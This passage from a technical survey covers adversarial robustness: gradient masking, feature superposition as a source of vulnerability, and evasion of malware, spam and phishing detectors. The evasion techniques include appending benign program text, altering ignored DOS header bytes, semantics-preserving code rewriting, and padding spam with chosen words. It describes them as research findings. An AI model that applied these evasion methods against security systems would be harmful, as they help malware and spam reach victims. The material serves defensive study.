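In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) first tried to make a better training set directly. They used a kernel model, which approximates a very wide network, because its output is an explicit function of its training images. Their method repeatedly attacks a batch of other images, then adjusts the training images to lower the loss on the attacked batch. With just 5,000 adjusted MNIST images, the model reached 96.3% ordinary accuracy and 76.6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3.

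Much of that robustness was gradient masking. Models trained on the adjusted images had gradients close to zero, and attacks that did not depend on those gradients succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem with the original robustified CIFAR-10 set once the budget was large enough. Here the training images alone were enough to mask gradients, an effect researchers had mostly attributed to deliberate defences.

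Li's group re-examined the set with AutoAttack and found a less complete failure. At the original ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on robustified images kept 18.9% accuracy, slightly below the 21.85% first reported under PGD. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it kept about 12.4%. Li's group notes that Tsilivis's group had trained without data augmentation. When Li's group did the same, its own figures fell to 8.2% and 4.3%. The original effect is therefore real but small, and it did not carry over to other kinds of learning, as a contrastive network trained on robustified images kept 0.23% accuracy.

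Two explanations remain for the gap at 8/255 (61.6% against 2.0%): bugs, which are weaknesses in a model that do not come from its data, and a return to non-robust features. Li's group had suggested that robust features alone are not enough, because a model can still have bugs. If bugs explain the gap, most successful attacks on the second network should be bugs. Crawford's group found that only 9.6% of these attacks scored below 0.10, and concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. At 3/255 the share was 40.3%, so bugs may still explain part of the gap at small budgets.

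As a further check, the group used this network as the filter for a second round of robustified images. The results mostly looked like the random starting pictures, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. With an adversarially trained filter, the pictures visibly take on the class of their new label. The second network had therefore learned from images of recognisable animals without relying on the features that make them recognisable. Crawford's group argues that a dataset's features depend partly on how a network processes the images. A designer who cleans the training images still has to control which of the remaining patterns the network learns.

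## Superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability

An attack can also succeed because of how a network stores its features, even if none of those features is spurious. Each layer of a network represents the input as a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. Layers seem to store many more features than they have dimensions. Storing the extra features along directions that are not perpendicular is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how small networks do this and suggested that it makes networks easier to attack.

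### Overlapping directions and interference

Suppose a layer stores each feature i along a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the input contains an amount aᵢ of that feature. The layer then holds the sum h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the next layer projects h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The first term is the correct amount, and the sum is interference from every other feature present, each weighted by its overlap vⱼ · vᵢ. Perpendicular directions have zero overlap, so they don't interfere. But an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some must overlap.

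Networks can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from most inputs, so few features interfere at once. They can also remove small amounts of interference by subtracting a small constant and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. However, an attacker can add a little of many features at once, a combination that normal inputs rarely contain.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a lower bound on the overlap between feature directions. For d directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, with each pair counted twice, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the total is at least 400, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. A single overlap of this size does little harm. But if the directions are spread evenly enough to reach the bound, an attacker who changes every feature in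 proportion to its overlap with a target feature can move the target's readout √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as far as the same ℓ2 budget would allow without overlaps.

### Three features in two dimensions

A hypothetical classifier has to decide which of three classes has the most evidence in the input. It stores the three amounts of evidence, x₁, x₂ and x₃, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), an arrangement from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Projecting onto each direction gives the scores:

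- Class 1: x₁ + 0.71x₃
- Class 2: x₂ − 0.71x₃
- Class 3: x₃ + 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

| | Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3 | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.50, 0.60, −0.07 | Class 2 |
| Feature 3 raised by 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.03 | Class 1 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence after the change, and feature 3 doesn't affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more. The classifier gets the altered input wrong only because feature 3's direction points partly towards feature 1's and partly away from feature 2's.

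Under an ℓ2 limit, a perturbation raises the score for class 1 relative to class 2 most when it changes each feature in proportion to the dot product of its direction with (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). The proportions are 1, −1 and 1.41, so the irrelevant feature changes the most. A perturbation of length 0.05 brings this input to the boundary. If the features had perpendicular directions in three dimensions, each score would equal the evidence for its class, and the classifier would change its answer only when the true class changed.

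The harm also depends on how the directions are arranged. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), raising feature 3 would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally, so the difference between them would not change.

### A task in which the true class is always known

Stevinson's group trained larger networks on a task of this kind. The input contains one or more numbers for each of k classes, and the true class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and computes k scores from them. The true class can be recalculated after any change to the input, so the group counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class.

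For a linear network, the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising a target class t over a source class s is:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the two scores. The group compared this prediction with attacks found by PGD, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave 0. Adding a ReLU to the network did not change the last two averages.

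This match is limited evidence for the superposition explanation, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack should therefore match it whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The control experiments are more informative. When the group gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. With two dimensions, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Having more classes may explain a little of this drop, since five classes in five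 dimensions gave 92.0%. But ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, far above the 11.1% for eight classes in two, so crowding matters much more than the number of classes.

### Transfer through shared geometry

A second network might store the third feature of the small example along (−0.71, 0.71). Raising that feature would then favour class 2, and the attack on the first network would fail on the second. But if the second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, the two networks have the same overlaps and the same best perturbation.

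Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the training data make networks settle on the same arrangement. For each of three kinds of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that had started from different random parameters:

- **Independent features.** The networks arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- **Paired features.** The features of two classes tended to appear together, which partly fixed the arrangement, and 33% transferred.
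- **Features correlated in a ring.** Each class's features tended to appear with those of its neighbours, which fixed the order of the directions, and 98% transferred.

The group's explanation is that a network arranges its features so that those that often appear together interfere little with each other, and stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in language models, where interventions based on interference patterns shared by two small models also shifted the behaviour of much larger ones.

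Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples to networks learning the same faint predictive patterns. On the superposition account, transfer only requires the networks to have the same overlaps between features. Under both accounts, transfer should be higher between networks trained on similar data, so a high transfer rate does not favour either. Shared overlaps could also be misclassified as a feature of the data under the measure from Crawford's group, as could any fault common to all the retrained networks.

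### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

Nobody has a complete list of the features an image network uses, so Stevinson's group studied the directions the last layer uses to compute each class's score. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, with a narrow layer just before the scores. For each successful attack, they computed how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score and correlated these values with the overlap between each class's direction and w_t − w_s, the target class's direction minus the source class's. They excluded the source and target classes because the attack is meant to change their scores. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

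The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last row shows accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between overlaps and attack effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on normal images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
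| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Accuracy on damaged images | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |

The narrowest networks classify normal images poorly, which could have distorted the correlation. But a ResNet-50 with the same narrow layers kept at least 94.5% accuracy, and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened.

When class directions are crowded, their overlaps predict much of what an attack does to the other classes, but the table gives little evidence that these overlaps make the networks vulnerable. Average overlap fell to a fifth of its original value, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. Stevinson and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, because accuracy on damaged images falls along with normal accuracy while accuracy under attack stays nearly flat. This inference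 is reasonable, but the flat accuracy is also evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause. The networks may have overlaps in earlier layers or some other weakness. The group claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and suggests that it may matter most when capacity is tight.

They also trained vision transformers without the narrow layer. The final representation had 384 dimensions, plenty of room for ten class directions, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, led the networks to use fewer. As they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Crowding can therefore shape attacks on networks without a deliberate bottleneck, although this test measured the pattern of the attacks and not how often they succeeded.

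### Whether robust networks have less superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is present less often, so they varied how rare the features were. Vulnerability increased with the number of features stored per dimension. Making features rarer also changes the data, however, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If overlap does make networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it.

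The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, where each feature overlaps with only one other.

Gorton and Lewis then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. At any given level of feature rarity, this lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their number of features per dimension, which is further evidence that the arrangement of features matters as well.

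To test a realistic network, the researchers used versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with adversarial budgets from 0 to 5. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Reconstruction error fell as robustness increased, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but Shi and colleagues point out that possible confounds remain untested. For example, activity that varies along fewer dimensions might also be easier to reconstruct.

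PGD attacks raised the number of active dictionary directions in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, as one would expect if an attack disturbs many overlapping features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis could not reduce superposition in ResNet18 to test whether that made it more robust, so their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the small networks.

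Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can either increase or decrease the effective number of features. They defined this number as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each dictionary feature's share of the total activity. Ten equally active features count as 10, but if one has 91% of the activity and the other nine have 1% each, they count as about 1.6. Adversarial training raised this number by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones.

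These results rule out the prediction that more robust networks always have fewer features. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because the measure counts active features and ignores the angles between them. They may also be compatible with the ImageNet result. Bereska and colleagues found that difficult tasks push networks towards fewer features, and ImageNet is difficult in that it has 1,000 classes.

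In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) adversarially trained a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. Elimadi identifies these with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. But the attack budget works out to about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could easily create or erase several of them. The network also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so the experiment can't show whether the removed features would have been useful to a classifier.

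### How this differs from the data-based theory

In the version of Stevinson's task with independent features, evidence for class 3 does not favour class 1 over class 2 anywhere in the data. An attacker can still use it to switch the classifier's output between those two classes, so the attack needs neither a spurious correlation nor a faint pattern of the target class. More data would not necessarily help because, according to Elhage and colleagues, the best network for rare features may still use superposition even with unlimited data.

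The accounts also differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that fragility depends on the data and on the changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it also depends on the network, because the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that decide the class and fragile if it overlaps with them.

Both accounts could be true of the same attack. In the three-feature example, the best perturbation adds the irrelevant feature, but it also adds evidence for class 1 and removes evidence for class 2. A new network trained on many such examples, labelled with the attacker's classes, could learn the relevant features and classify normal inputs better than chance. Gorton and Lewis explain the success of the mislabelled training sets in a similar way.

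Spurious correlations can still influence which features overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts, and found that words with related meanings formed clusters, especially with weight decay. By contrast, in Stevinson's synthetic task, features that appeared together tended to get directions that did not interfere. If a network trained on cows in meadows stores "grass" along a direction partly aligned with "cow", an attacker can raise the score for "cow" by adding a faint grass texture. The correlation creates no such overlap if the network stores the two features along perpendicular directions.

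## Evading malware and spam detectors through incidental features

Attacks on image classifiers usually have a limit on how far the pixels may change. People who send malware or spam can add megabytes to a file or hundreds of words to a message, but the file must still do its damage and the message must still make its sales pitch. They therefore tend to edit the parts that the harmful function does not depend on, which often contain spurious features.

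### The altered file must still work

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define this constraint formally. Let z be the original file, T a sequence of edits, and φ the step that converts a file into the numbers a classifier reads. The attacker's problem is:

minimise f(φ(T(z))), subject to z and T(z) giving the same result on every test in a chosen set

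The function f is negative when the detector assigns the class the attacker wants. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on tests, such as checking that both programs produce the same output from the same input. The attacker can also make only certain kinds of edit, the altered file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edits must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

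An attacker can seldom change one feature of a program without changing others. Adding a harmless function, for instance, also means adding the supporting code it needs. If the original features are x and the attacker wants to change them by δ, the working file has features x + δ + η, where η is the side effect. The attacker usually can't compute η in advance, and it can raise or lower the classifier's score.

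An attacker working under this constraint is using a spurious feature only if the detector gives weight to incidental parts of a file because they correlate with the label in the training data. A program that steals passwords is malicious whatever else it contains, so adding a harmless component never changes its true class. But harmless components appear mostly in harmless files, so a classifier that adds up evidence will rate a file that contains them as more likely to be harmless. The attackers in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, who could only add keywords, relied on this.

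Pierazzi's group observes that the features clean-up can disturb are often spurious and that developers usually fix these first, so it considers an attack stronger if it avoids them. Its own attack on Android malware detectors copies working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both a well-known linear detector and a hardened version, and took a few minutes per app. The copied code is hard to strip out, but it is still spurious evidence of harmlessness because the malicious part of the app still runs.

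### Spam padded with innocent words

Spammers write "vi@gra" for "Viagra" to hide their sales pitch from filters while keeping it intact. They also add innocent words that have nothing to do with the pitch. Lowd and Meek measured how well these added words help spam get past filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005).

They attacked two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence:

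log-odds of spam = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

If a word appears in 4% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam, its presence divides a message's odds of being spam by 4. Five such words would reduce odds of 1,000 to 1 to roughly even. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, also adds up word weights, but its training chooses the weights that best separate the two classes.

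Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because most email was already spam and much of it contained random words. Adding frequent English words helped spam get through, but a typical blocked message needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Lowd and Meek then chose words that were common in public collections of ordinary English but rare in public collections of spam. They also simulated a spammer who could send test messages and see which the filter blocked. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

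| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Any words that pass a test | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most effective words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures for public lists use the best collection for each filter, which a real spammer would have to guess. With the worst collections, the attack needed 257 and 735 words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a practitioner's review published in Virus Bulletin in 2006, cites Lowd and Meek as showing that random or common words are ineffective against naive Bayes. That is fair for those two methods, but it does not hold for words selected by comparing ordinary English with spam.

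The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but an attacker who could send test messages needed to add far fewer words to get spam past it. The filter put large weights on a few words typical of legitimate mail, which helped it classify ordinary mail but also meant that adding any of those words to spam had a large effect.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had without an attack. A word that spammers overuse stops being evidence of legitimate mail, so the spurious correlation disappears from the new training data. However, the retrained filters were tested against the same word lists, and Lowd and Meek say they hope filters can be retrained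 faster than spammers can find new words.

### The Cylance case

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported a similar weakness in Cylance's commercial antivirus product, which uses a neural network to classify programs. They appended text from a harmless program to malware, and the product then classified most of the files as harmless. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*, the text came from a video game's main program, and the test covered 384 malicious files. Many scores rose from −900 (clearly malicious) to +900 (clearly harmless).

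CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability note, gives the reported success rate for the bypass as about 85%. Cylance's own tests found 50%. CERT does not explain the difference, but concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate because the attacker does not have to rewrite the malware.

The game's text is spurious evidence, but the network may not have learned to rely on it by accident. CERT attributes the weakness partly to unusual design choices meant to let the product recognise approved software. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, suggests that the developers had trained the product not to flag this game, perhaps because the game had triggered too many false alarms. Such an exception works well for the game itself, but an attacker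 can exploit it by copying the text into another file.

Cylance first told reporters that it was checking whether the bypass was real or a result of misconfiguration. It then confirmed the problem and distributed a fix that added controls to detect tampering with the features before they reach the model, changed the model to detect when some features carry disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

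Cylance said the vulnerability was fully fixed. CERT expected the patch to stop attacks using the specific text that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on successful attacks against similar neural networks in face recognition and driving, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. CERT advised customers to add other layers of detection and developers to keep using traditional methods alongside machine learning.

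### What a network that reads raw bytes relies on

Cylance's design is proprietary, so researchers have mostly studied MalConv, a published network that takes a Windows program as a long sequence of bytes, with no features chosen in advance. A program file contains headers that tell the system how to load it, sections of code and data, unused gaps, and an old header kept only for compatibility with a much earlier operating system. Modern Windows ignores nearly all of the old header.

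Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files, less than 1% of the input to the MalConv network. When they used gradients to choose the bytes, 60% of the files evaded detection, but random bytes had little effect. The attack worked even though the network was much less sensitive to bytes at the end of a file than to those near the start.

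This attack changes an incidental part of the file, but it may not exploit a spurious feature. The optimised bytes formed a pattern specific to each file, and the experiment does not show that such patterns are more common in harmless programs than in malware. If they aren't, the attack exploited a weakness in the network rather than a correlation in the data.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, looked directly at which bytes MalConv relies on. They used a method called integrated gradients, which compares an input x with a neutral baseline x′ and gives each feature i a share of the difference between the two scores:

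IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For example, if the score is x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each feature gets a share of 0.5, and the shares add up to the full score of 1. Demetrio's group used an empty file as the baseline and added up the shares for each part of the program. The code had substantial influence, but the main headers had more than any other part. The old header also received weight, even though it has nothing to do with what a modern program does.

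Demetrio and colleagues then altered only those bytes of the DOS header that Windows ignores, and 52 of 60 malware samples evaded MalConv. They conclude that MalConv relies on spurious features, and suggest that it may have learned a correlation between the class and the way headers are formed.

The experiment proves that a functionless region can control the network's output, but it is weaker evidence that the network learned a correlation. Demetrio and colleagues say that most of the old header is the same in every Windows program, so those bytes cannot be correlated with the label. They can still receive weight under integrated gradients because the empty baseline lacks them, just as a constant term contributes to every score. The network may have responded strongly to unfamiliar values there because nothing in training penalized it for doing so. The main headers do vary between programs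 and are a better candidate for a spurious correlation, but the attack did not change them.

Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) later measured how much weight the irrelevant regions receive, in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*. They applied integrated gradients to MalConv and to BBDNN, a deeper network of the same general type, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs. The table gives each region's share of the total squared attribution. The last row covers everything else, including the main headers.

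| Region | MalConv, harmless | MalConv, malware | BBDNN, harmless | BBDNN, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54% | 51% | 48% | 55% |
| Unused space between sections | 26% | 9% | 41% | 11% |
| Old header | 5% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Everything else | 16% | 33% | 9% | 31% |

About half the weight falls on the code, where harmful behaviour usually lies, so both networks use it. Unused space matters much more in harmless programs than in harmful ones. But the harmless programs all came from the system folder of one fresh Windows installation, so the gap could partly reflect how one company builds its software. Perasso's group calls the analysis preliminary. The analysis also squares the attributions, which emphasises a few large values, so the shares are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

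### Rewriting the part that does the harm

If evasion depended only on irrelevant regions of a file, a defender could delete them before classifying the file. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Malware Makeover* that removing added bytes defeats attacks that rely on them. They then tested whether an attacker could succeed by changing the working code instead.

Different sequences of instructions can do the same thing. A program can subtract 4 from a number or add −4, and it can often carry out two independent steps in either order. Lucas's group used such equivalences to rewrite malware without changing what it does. They attacked two networks that they had trained without file headers, both about 99% accurate on new files, and a third, publicly available network that reads headers. For each network, they chose 100 malicious files that it had identified as malicious with high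 confidence.

Random rewriting got no more than four of the 100 files past any one network, even with 200 variants of each file. The group then kept a change only if it moved the network's internal representation of the file in the direction that the gradient favoured. With this rule, rewriting the code in place succeeded on up to 52% of files, counting a file if at least one of ten attempts worked. It was most effective against the network that reads headers. A second method, which moved pieces of code elsewhere in the file and filled the gaps with instructions that have no overall effect, succeeded on at least 92% of files against all three networks. Some variants also evaded commercial antivirus products, in certain cases with a success rate of 85%.

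A detector can therefore be easy to evade even if it never sees the headers. The more successful method inserts filler instructions, which are incidental, so it doesn't test rewriting alone. The in-place method adds nothing and still succeeds on up to half the files, which makes it the clearer counterexample to the idea that attackers must rely on irrelevant regions.

The choice between equivalent instructions does not affect what a program does, so it would be a spurious feature if malware authors tended to use one form and other programmers another, perhaps because they use different compilers. But a detector may instead have learned to recognise a harmful routine in only one of its forms, as a spam filter may detect "Viagra" but not "vi@gra". In that case it relies on a core behaviour but measures it badly. A third possible explanation is a blind spot. Requiring the program's function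 to stay the same ensures that the attacker has not altered the behaviour that makes the file malicious, but it does not show whether the altered feature was correlated with the label in the training data. Lucas and colleagues' experiments were not designed to test this.

### Artefacts in the training data

*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) examines the training data instead of attacking the detector. It studies packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents until it runs. Malware authors use packing to hide their code, while ordinary companies use it to protect theirs. In many collections, malware is packed far more often than harmless software, so a classifier can learn to treat packing as a sign of malware.

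Mohammed and Zhang built six datasets of 8,792 programs, half of them malicious. All the malware was packed, and the share of harmless programs that were packed rose from none to all across the datasets. They trained a neural network on each dataset, fitted simple decision trees to imitate its classifications, and inspected the most important features by hand. Between 85% and 90% of these features were unrelated to harmful behaviour.

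When none of the harmless programs in the dataset were packed, the network relied mainly on traces that a common compiler leaves in unpacked code. When some were packed, it relied most on fragments of the certificates that software companies use to sign their products, and it still did so when every program was packed. A classifier built from 500 decision trees showed the same pattern. Adding packed harmless programs therefore led the models to use a different spurious feature rather than the program's behaviour.

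The design makes this outcome likely, though. Packing conceals code, and the datasets contained no unpacked malware, so the models had little harmful behaviour to learn from. Mohammed and Zhang also did not try to evade the classifiers. A valid signature is hard to forge, but copied certificate fragments might fool a model that only detects fragments and doesn't check validity, which would need to be tested.

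A detector also need not use every artefact in its data. *Trouble With Time* (2026) examines the compile timestamps in EMBER2024, a large malware dataset. These record when someone built a program, but they can be false. A separate model learned to recognise obviously bad timestamps from other features of the files. If the malware detectors relied on the same signals, their scores should correlate with each feature group's contribution to the timestamp model. The study computed nine such correlations for each group, across three detectors and three selections of files. They varied widely, and for all but one group the range included zero. This is evidence against a strong, consistent link between those signals and the detectors' scores, although the detectors could still use timestamps in ways a simple correlation would miss.

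### What real attackers do

The experiments show what an attacker could do, often assuming full access to the detector. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. A security company gave them access to the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

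The methods were simple, and many pages used more than one. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. None of this requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks against text recognition for decades.

A logo is only partly an incidental feature of a phishing page. The real company's site has it too, so it does not make a page fraudulent, but a phishing page needs some resemblance to the real site to deceive its victims. An attacker who removes the logo to avoid detection may therefore deceive fewer people, whereas a spammer who adds innocent words to the end of a message loses very little.

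Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how anyone made these pages, because it is rarely possible to tell from an image whether the attacker used gradients or guesswork. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen an optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

The group also describes economic reasons to expect simple methods. Facebook's spam defences check for automation, suspicious accounts and unusual activity before they classify the content, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not optimising an adversarial example. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without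 changing how the pages looked, the winning team of two needed only 320 queries, but they worked on it over 42 days and drew on detailed knowledge of web pages. A lone contestant finished within 12 days using 608 queries.

Later work mostly repeats these conclusions without new observations of attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an earlier statement that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics staged some of the best-known "real-world" cases without malicious intent. The Cylance bypass also came from researchers, who withheld the technical details.

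Attackers without access to gradients can still use a detector's output to guide their changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Lucas's group tested a version of its attack that uses only the detector's reported probability of malware and keeps each rewrite that lowers it. An attacker can guess that innocent words help a message pass a filter or that a phishing detector relies on logos. The right combination of equivalent instructions is much harder to guess, as the failure of random rewriting showed, so this kind of evasion needs feedback from the detector or a good substitute for it.

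## Evading image and text classifiers through visible spurious cues

The incidental features of a photograph or a sentence are usually visible, such as the grass behind a cow, a note stuck to a fruit or the word "not", whereas malware authors can hide their edits in bytes that nobody reads. An attacker who uses these visible features gives up keeping the pixel changes tiny, but often doesn't have to compute anything.

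### Why training picks up the easy cue first

Spurious features gain weight in training because they lower the loss, but that alone does not explain why a network would favour a spurious feature over a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) explain this with a proof for a small artificial problem.

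Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The true label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these two numbers predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label in most examples but has the opposite sign in a small share λ of them. The remaining numbers are random.

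The network has one hidden layer and learns by ordinary gradient steps, in two main stages:

1. While the network's outputs are still close to zero, its weights for both features grow by a constant proportion at each step. The spurious weight also gets an extra push, because the third number correlates with the label without help from the others. The matching push for the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or 100 when d is 10,000. The spurious feature soon determines almost every answer.
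2. The network now gets most examples right by a wide margin, so they hardly affect the gradient any more. Both features grow more slowly, and the XOR feature, which is far behind, does not catch up during the period the proof covers. The exceptions still cause large errors but are too rare to make up the difference.

The theorem holds when exceptions to the spurious correlation are very rare (λ well below 1/log d). After about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the correlation and 0% on the exceptions. An attacker can turn an example that follows the correlation into an exception by flipping a single number, which changes the network's answer but not the true label.

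If exceptions are more common, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns XOR using a separate group of neurons, but retains the spurious feature. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the spurious weight has settled. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the core feature emerges more than four times as slowly in the second case. Image networks are much deeper, and a real background is more complicated than a single number, so the theorem can't predict how much a particular image classifier will depend on the background.

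### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers of the time depended on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to create ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified roughly 40% to 50% of normal images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

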